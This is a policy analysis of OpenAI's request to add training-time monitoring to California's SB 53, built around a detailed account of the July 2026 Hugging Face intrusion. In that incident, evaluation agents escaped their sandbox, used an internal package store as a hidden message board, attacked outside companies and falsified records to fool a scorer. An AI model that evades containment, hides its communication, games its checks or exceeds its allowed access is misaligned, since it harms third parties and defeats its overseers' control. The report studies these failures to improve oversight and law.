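# OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of frontier AI models during training and evaluation

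## What OpenAI asked California to change

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's safety law for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop a model from getting around its developer's security controls. OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

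A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped the test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state official said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a document explaining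 how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers must also report certain "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. A duty to monitor would be different because the state would choose one practice and require it.

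### From training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. In early training, the model mostly predicts the next piece of text in huge collections of documents, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve those predictions. The model takes no actions in the world at this stage.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many of these tasks now involve tools. The model can run code, open files or operate other programs, and may take hundreds of steps before receiving a score. Developers normally confine this work to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. OpenAI slowed this stage in August 2026. In the edition of its policy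 newsletter that repeated the California request, OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers evaluate partly trained models as well as finished ones, and may resume training after a bad result, so training and evaluation overlap. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The developer gives the model hacking problems, sometimes with its usual safeguards reduced to measure its full ability. Because these tests deliberately prompt behavior that would be alarming elsewhere, their safety depends on how well the test environment contains the model.

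Before release, a company's own staff often use the model for programming and research. Under SB 53, deployment starts only when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use that isn't mainly to develop or evaluate it.

A model that only writes text is mostly harmless before release, since somebody has to read the text and act on it, but a model with tools can act directly. Suppose a developer gives it a problem and rewards a correct answer. The model may find that the easiest way to get the answer is through a computer it was never supposed to touch. If the sandbox has a flaw, the model can reach that computer and harm its owner, even if the model has no customers. The July intrusion followed this pattern, with models looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Developers build many of their release safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests or closing abusive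 accounts, to prevent misuse by customers, so these safeguards do little when a model goes wrong with no customer involved.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill and welcomed the request. According to Calvin, the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to have OpenAI say it. The Next Web reported his post.

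The Next Web also observed that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California did nothing. OpenAI soon answered much of that. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluations that involve tools. It had gone further with Astra, its newest model at the time, and was monitoring all of the model's work, including its written reasoning. An amendment would therefore have required OpenAI to continue something it was already doing. The effect on other developers would have depended on what they were already doing and on exactly what the law told them to look for.

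### What developers would have to watch for

The post was short, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes it most fully. OpenAI asked for an amendment "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". SB 53 does not use the term "potential serious incident", so its meaning depends on OpenAI's explanation. After the word "namely", OpenAI described "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

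The Next Web read this as a narrow definition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in Fortune, treated it as a set of examples, with developers watching for serious incidents "such as" break-ins to computer systems or access to confidential information. The Next Web's reading fits the wording better, because "namely" usually introduces everything the writer means, while "such as" introduces examples. But one adverb is not strong evidence here, since a LinkedIn post isn't drafted as carefully as a statute, and OpenAI left out the explanatory phrase when it repeated the request in its newsletter.

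If the phrase is a definition, developers would have to watch only for a model getting past an outside organization's security in a way that could expose that organization's secrets. This closely describes the Hugging Face intrusion. But it would arguably not cover a model that wiped another company's database without reading anything confidential, or one that knocked a hospital's website offline. The same is true of a model that falsified its own activity logs or secretly sabotaged its developer's safety research, since neither act involves a third party. OpenAI's separate request about internal security controls might cover some of these cases, but it concerned protections against a model getting past the controls, and a developer can strengthen those protections without watching what the model does.

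The word "could" broadens the definition. A developer would have to look for conduct capable of leading to a breach, so a failed attempt would count, and perhaps preparation for one. This matters especially for a monitoring rule, because an alert is most useful before any damage occurs.

If the phrase is only an example, all of the cases above might count as serious incidents, and so might unforeseen ones. The duty would then be wider and vaguer, and a company would find it harder to know whether it had complied. The legislature, or an agency acting for it, would have to say how serious an incident must be, or each developer would decide for itself. The choice probably affects what a developer must do after monitoring more than how much it must monitor. To catch a break-in, a developer has to review a model's tool use generally, and the same review could turn up a deleted database or a doctored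 log. The definition would determine which of those findings the law required a developer to look for and take seriously.

OpenAI's position had broadened by September, when Lehane wrote that developers should have to monitor for misalignment in general, meaning a model's pursuit of an objective in ways that go against human intentions or set limits. That covers the falsified logs and the spoiled research. But he was arguing for industry standards and federal rules, and did not present this as an explanation of the California request.

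"Training or evaluation" also does not clearly cover internal use. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to fix some software is neither training nor testing it, and the model may have wider access to company systems in that job than it ever had in a sandbox. In September, Lehane described OpenAI's own plans as covering internal use. A bill that copied the August wording would leave it unclear whether developers had to monitor models during internal use.

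### A request without a bill

The post was a public request by a company and had no legal force. It did not specify which developers would have to monitor their models, how closely they would have to do so, who would receive the alerts, or what would happen to those that failed to comply. A bill would normally include these details. Neither OpenAI nor any California legislator appears to have published the text of an amendment in August or in the months since.

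OpenAI may have wanted more changes than the post listed. Its newsletter described the monitoring and cybersecurity requests as "among other provisions". Lehane later said the company had "advocated in California" for prompt written notice to organizations whose systems a model breaks into. That request does not appear in the accounts of the post in Engadget, The Next Web and Fortune.

The request came in the last days of the California legislature's session, and Politico, which first reported it, said it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through. Neither Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Wiener answered Politico's questions, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, on 3 September, Wiener joined the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois in a public appeal to the laboratories. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores,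 Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a jointly negotiated agreement to pace AI development, with outside parties able to verify it, but did not mention amending SB 53.

On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, which had already passed the legislature. Lehane describes them as covering independent organizations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. None would have required developers to monitor a model during training. The governor had until 30 September to sign the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). According to Ziosi, California's unfinished tasks in November still included making sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

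The governor's office has not ruled out a change. Asked about Newsom's veto of an earlier, stricter bill, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The spokesperson was defending the law in general and did not commit Newsom to any particular amendment.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI presented the request as a step toward a national rule. Congress can set one standard for the whole country and override state laws that conflict with it, but it had not done so for frontier AI, and states had begun to legislate on their own. OpenAI prefers an approach it calls "reverse federalism," in which states pass compatible laws, their common content becomes a national baseline in practice, and Congress eventually writes that baseline into federal law.

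Lehane (2026) gave the fullest account in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, five weeks before the LinkedIn post. He wrote that state laws should all require developers to publish a safety framework and risk assessments of their models, report serious safety incidents, and submit to independent audits. In his view, California had supplied the disclosure rules, New York had shown that a second state could adopt the approach, and Illinois had added independent verification. He warned against "policy creep", by which he meant states adding provisions until companies faced a patchwork of differing laws. He also said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

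Monitoring during training was not among the three elements. OpenAI urged states in July to keep to that short common list, then asked California in August to add to it. The two positions can be reconciled. Lehane wrote in September that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and the July intrusion had given the company a reason to think the list was too short. But the strategy as he had described it works only if the states act together. If California added a monitoring duty and New York and Illinois did not, the three states' laws would match less well than before.

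Calvin questioned the term in the same post in which he welcomed the monitoring request, writing, "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me." He has a point, since states have often tried out rules that Congress later took up, but this plan differs in that a company is trying to coordinate the states' rules. Gizmodo, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes the plan more critically as a state-by-state lobbying campaign to make the patchwork as favorable to OpenAI as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a uniform rule spares a developer the cost of meeting several different ones, and a developer that helps draft the first version has some influence over how demanding later ones are.

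A monitoring requirement in a single state might be enough to change practice across the country. A company can switch off a product feature in one state, but it trains a model once for every market. If California required a developer to monitor that training run, the monitoring would also cover the model used in New York and Illinois.

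## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and released a long technical timeline later that month. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published an outside review of the models' behavior the same day. The three accounts agree on the main events, but only OpenAI's covers what its staff noticed and when, which is the information most relevant to a monitoring rule.

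### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and write a working attack on it. Each task hides a piece of data called a flag, and the model retrieves it to prove that the attack worked. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

For these runs OpenAI left out the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its public products. The models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers get. In later experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. If the result holds, OpenAI could probably have kept some of the protections on,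 because a model told to stay within bounds can still attack its assigned target.

The remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent (a running copy of a model, equipped with tools) worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and agents on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that was connected to the internet.

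Many of the tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The behavior began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the agents began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's investigators later searched the records of a training run for the main model in the incident and found that the model had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as the run went on. It had sometimes earned a reward for doing so.

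On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. Their activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and set up a new message board the same day.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents combined credentials like these with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extract secrets from its servers, and by that afternoon they were running commands there. They spread through its network over the weekend, until the company cut them off on Monday, 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the company's timeline,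 which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. Outside reviewers who read the agents' messages and reasoning concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, so that a cheat would pass (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right flag for any task, but the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes a further check on whether the model used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

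### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on the site, and the company checked that its published software was clean. An agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it.

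The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI's (2026) updates to its July disclosure, they relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. The agents also took over a test application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base, but they did not breach Modal's own platform. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI and read 956 secrets stored there, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

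The agents did little damage relative to the access they had. Their credentials could have exposed much more of Hugging Face's business, but they used them almost entirely in pursuit of one test. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more harm.

### How many models took part

Press accounts differ on how many models were involved, sometimes within one article. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, mentions one model in the headline and several in the text. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI kept for internal work. A third model, also internal, was involved only in the activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. It came from the same family as Astra but had gone through different later training.

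Some of the confusion comes from counting agents instead of models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents were on the message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 there, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and found that about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. They attribute roughly 95% of the attacking agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

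OpenAI at first called the research model "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it had never meant to release the model. A safety requirement that applied only to models being prepared for release would therefore not have covered this model, which did most of the damage.

### The warnings OpenAI had

The table gives the main dates and counts the days from 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

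| Date (2026) | Event | Days from first breach |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access | About 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents control Artifactory and takes it offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
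| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an unidentified AI system | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | 10 after |

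Both documents that OpenAI published on 26 August mention the late-May sighting, which led to no action. The shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes of the incident.

The alert of 27 June was more specific. A security tool had detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The responders may have felt that tracing the alarm to a hacking test explained it, since such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before the alert, but OpenAI does not record anyone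 noticing this until 5 July.

After the outage that day, responders treated the matter as a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker. Two days later the tests were running again, with the same kind of agents working on the same impossible tasks. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

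OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and the end of the attack on 13 July. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most coding-agent use by its staff, but not on these evaluations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, describes the early signs as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

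Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents broke out of their container and took control of the machine it ran on.

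OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted this detail from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

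In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the activity on 19 July, a later episode in OpenAI's own network six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. Once it made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, in the 22 days between the alert of 27 June and the alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down.

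### A failure of judgment

An intrusion like this can go unstopped because no signal reaches anyone, because people see a signal but don't think it is serious, or because they think it is serious but continue the work anyway. OpenAI's record best supports the second explanation, that people underestimated how serious the signals were. On 27 June the tool worked, and people investigated and understood much of what was happening, but they decided it did not justify stopping the run.

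The record suggests a lack of warning signals during the week of the attack. OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors probably would have noticed something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to join because they judged it unethical. But the estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior after studying the incident. Even with an alert, someone would still have had to stop the run, which the staff on duty had chosen not to do two weeks earlier.

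No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI judged the tests too dangerous and was ignored or overruled. The closest case was on 5 July, when responders saw a serious problem and shut the service down, but the tests resumed before anyone in charge understood the cause. This evidence comes from OpenAI, which had not finished reviewing its decisions when it published the report. All three of its alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends, though the company does not mention staffing as a factor.

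A requirement to monitor evaluations might have changed what happened between 8 and 11 July, when the reasoning monitors were not running. It would have made little difference on 27 June unless it also required someone to act on that day's alert.

### The limits of the outside review

METR and Redwood Research could not test this account of the warnings in their review. OpenAI set the review period at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers examined dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the training runs in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions, almost all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, how they collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. The effectiveness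 of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were out of scope.

Within those limits, the reviewers had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. After they raised questions about gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

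The reviewers could not run the research model that had done most of the attacking, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyze them. Wijk and colleagues caught Sol making errors and accepting the agents' accounts of events too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified entries in at least 7% of their records, apparently in small tests aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, but the reviewers state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

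The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it provides no evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but the technical report does not separate what CrowdStrike confirmed from what OpenAI concluded.

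### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents with their own models, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one company's package store. The outside reviewers also mention reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards.

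## What SB 53 already requires, and why it did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state lawmakers on 10 August that California heard about these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the hearing. SB 53 had been in force for seven months by then. It requires developers to report incidents to the state, but its list of reportable incidents is short, and most entries apply only if the incident causes actual harm.

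### Duties at each stage of development

SB 53's central duty applies only to large frontier developers, who must publish and follow a document on managing catastrophic risk, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute in full. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

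The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the steps it takes to reduce the danger, its use of outside assessors, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The statute sets no standard for any of these. The developer describes its own approach and must then follow that description. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years.

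Developers must also produce a second document, the transparency report, by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The requirement does not cover models that are never released outside the company, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

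Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing. They are exempt from California's public records law, and only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read them. Snow told the hearing that his office can receive the summaries, but he did not say whether any had arrived.

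Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can file these reports. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send. It may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public will see only anonymized, combined information in an annual report starting in 2027.

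| Stage | What SB 53 requires | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A framework covering dangerous abilities and the security of unreleased models; no express duty to monitor | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Evaluation | The same framework, including how the developer assesses risk and uses outside assessors; no express duty to monitor | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
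| Internal use | A summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months by default | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Release | A transparency report, with risk assessments if the developer is large | All frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident, at any stage | A report within 15 days, or a warning within 24 hours if lives are at risk | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour warning |

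At every stage, frontier developers must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

A large frontier developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to report them. Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI may have violated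 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

### What the law covers before release

SB 53 applies to models that nobody outside the company can use. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with enough planned computing power. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from deploying it. A framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

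The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September that year, explained that legislators added the internal-use summaries because transparency reports cover only released models, while "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". Committee staff expected the bill to give some insight into the whole process, starting with initial training.

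In practice, that insight depends heavily on what each company decides to write down. The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model) against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This provision deals with theft and tampering, but a model can send commands to another company's servers while its weights stay where the developer stored them.

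The rules on internal use come closer to the July events, but the statute does not define internal use. An engineer who writes software with a model is clearly using it, but the statute does not settle whether running the same model through a hacking test counts as use or development. A developer could argue that testing is development, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately. Cal OES could answer that testing is one of the main things a company does with an unreleased model, and that the risk of the model circumventing oversight is the same whether it is being tested or writing software.

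The duty to send summaries also covers only "any assessment" the developer has made, and the statute sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that if a law requires a report only after an assessment, and doesn't specify what the assessment must contain, a company has a reason to do a weaker one or none. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large frontier developer to have and follow a framework for assessing internal use, although the developer writes that framework itself.

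No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to monitor a model's behavior while training or testing it. The word "monitoring" appears in the legislature's opening findings, which describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. It also appears in the definition of a reportable incident, which covers a model subverting its developer's "controls or monitoring", but the law does not expressly require the developer to have any monitoring.

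An earlier draft came slightly closer to requiring monitoring. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis of 16 July describes a version in which developers had to publish the procedures they would use "to monitor critical safety incidents". The final law instead has them describe how they identify and respond to such incidents. The change probably matters little, because the draft set no minimum for the procedures and a company can hardly identify an incident without some monitoring. Under either wording, a large frontier developer that promises in its framework to monitor training is bound by that promise.

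The reporting deadlines also depend on monitoring, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that doesn't notice an incident has nothing to report, and SB 53 does not expressly penalize it for failing to look for one.

### The categories that require harm

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena, writing within weeks of the intrusion, compared it with each kind and found that three require actual harm. What OpenAI and outside reviewers published in August does not change Arnold and Llerena's conclusion about those three.

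One category covers unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the intrusion, so the category does not apply, even if the agents reached model weights.

Another covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The agents' conduct fits the definition of such a risk quite well, because they carried out a cyberattack with no human directing it and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was not large enough. The definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the natural reading is that the risk materializes only when harm on that scale happens. Hugging Face lost control of servers and had to replace credentials, which costs money, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. A fall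 in a company's market value would not count toward the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value from property damage.

In everyday language, "loss of control" best describes what happened in July, but SB 53 does not define the phrase. When lawmakers raised the subject on 10 August, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings, and that whether it applies depends on several factors, including whether the model was working toward the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it. He declined to classify the intrusion until the company had finished investigating. The question hardly matters for SB 53, because loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. This category would not cover a model that escaped every restraint its developer had built and wrecked another company's computers but physically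 hurt no one.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that these limits leave "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about a serious cyberattack. She said loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That overstates the threshold, since a single injury is enough. Her broader complaint is right, because most cyberattacks injure nobody and few cost close to $1 billion.

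### The deception category

The remaining category requires a developer to report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. Some press accounts described the exclusion more broadly and treated it as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

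Researchers run tests of that kind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. Excluding such tests makes sense, because a company that had to report every deception it deliberately provoked would have a reason to stop looking for deception.

ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not whether a model would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the intrusion arguably falls outside the exclusion, since the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is designed to make models defeat security controls, and that its agents did this, though against the wrong target. But this reply does not account for the word "deceptive", and defeating OpenAI's own containment was not one of the assigned tasks.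 The exclusion is even harder to apply to the agents' behavior in May, because some of it took place in training.

The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell, because nobody had yet published whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The outside review in August found that agents had falsified some of the records of their work, which is deception in the ordinary sense. Those records came from a test that OpenAI ran, so it was probably also deception against the developer.

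SB 53 covers deception only if the model deceives its developer and does so to subvert the developer's controls. In the published record, the deception and the escape mostly happened separately. The agents apparently aimed the false entries at the automatic scorer, which grades a model's answers but does not restrain the model. They defeated OpenAI's controls mostly by exploiting software flaws, and they often wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Using stolen credentials also involves a kind of pretense, but the agents used them against Hugging Face and other outside companies, not against OpenAI.

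A lawyer arguing for disclosure could reasonably say that fooling a scorer subverts a control, because part of a scorer's job is to catch cheating. The agents also wrote private messages to one another in a store that OpenAI had set up for software packages, and disguising communication as something else can be deceptive. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, particularly if the definition depends on the agent's intent.

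They expected the condition about catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet. They argued that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with no injuries and limited cost falls far short of mass casualties or a $1 billion loss. The case that the condition was met is stronger than they allow. Snow told lawmakers that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved companies. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Anyone who had doubted that models could carry one out had reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

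However, the grammar of the provision favors the narrower view. The phrase "in a manner that demonstrates" the added risk modifies the use of deceptive techniques, so the deception itself must demonstrate the risk. Agents experimenting with false log entries to improve a test score are little evidence of catastrophic risk. The break-in is much stronger evidence, but it did not depend on deceiving OpenAI.

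On the published evidence, the intrusion probably was not reportable, because of the risk condition and the missing link between the deception and the escape. The fact that OpenAI was running a test is not enough on its own to support that conclusion. A developer could still reasonably have decided to report the intrusion.

### How the list narrowed in 2025

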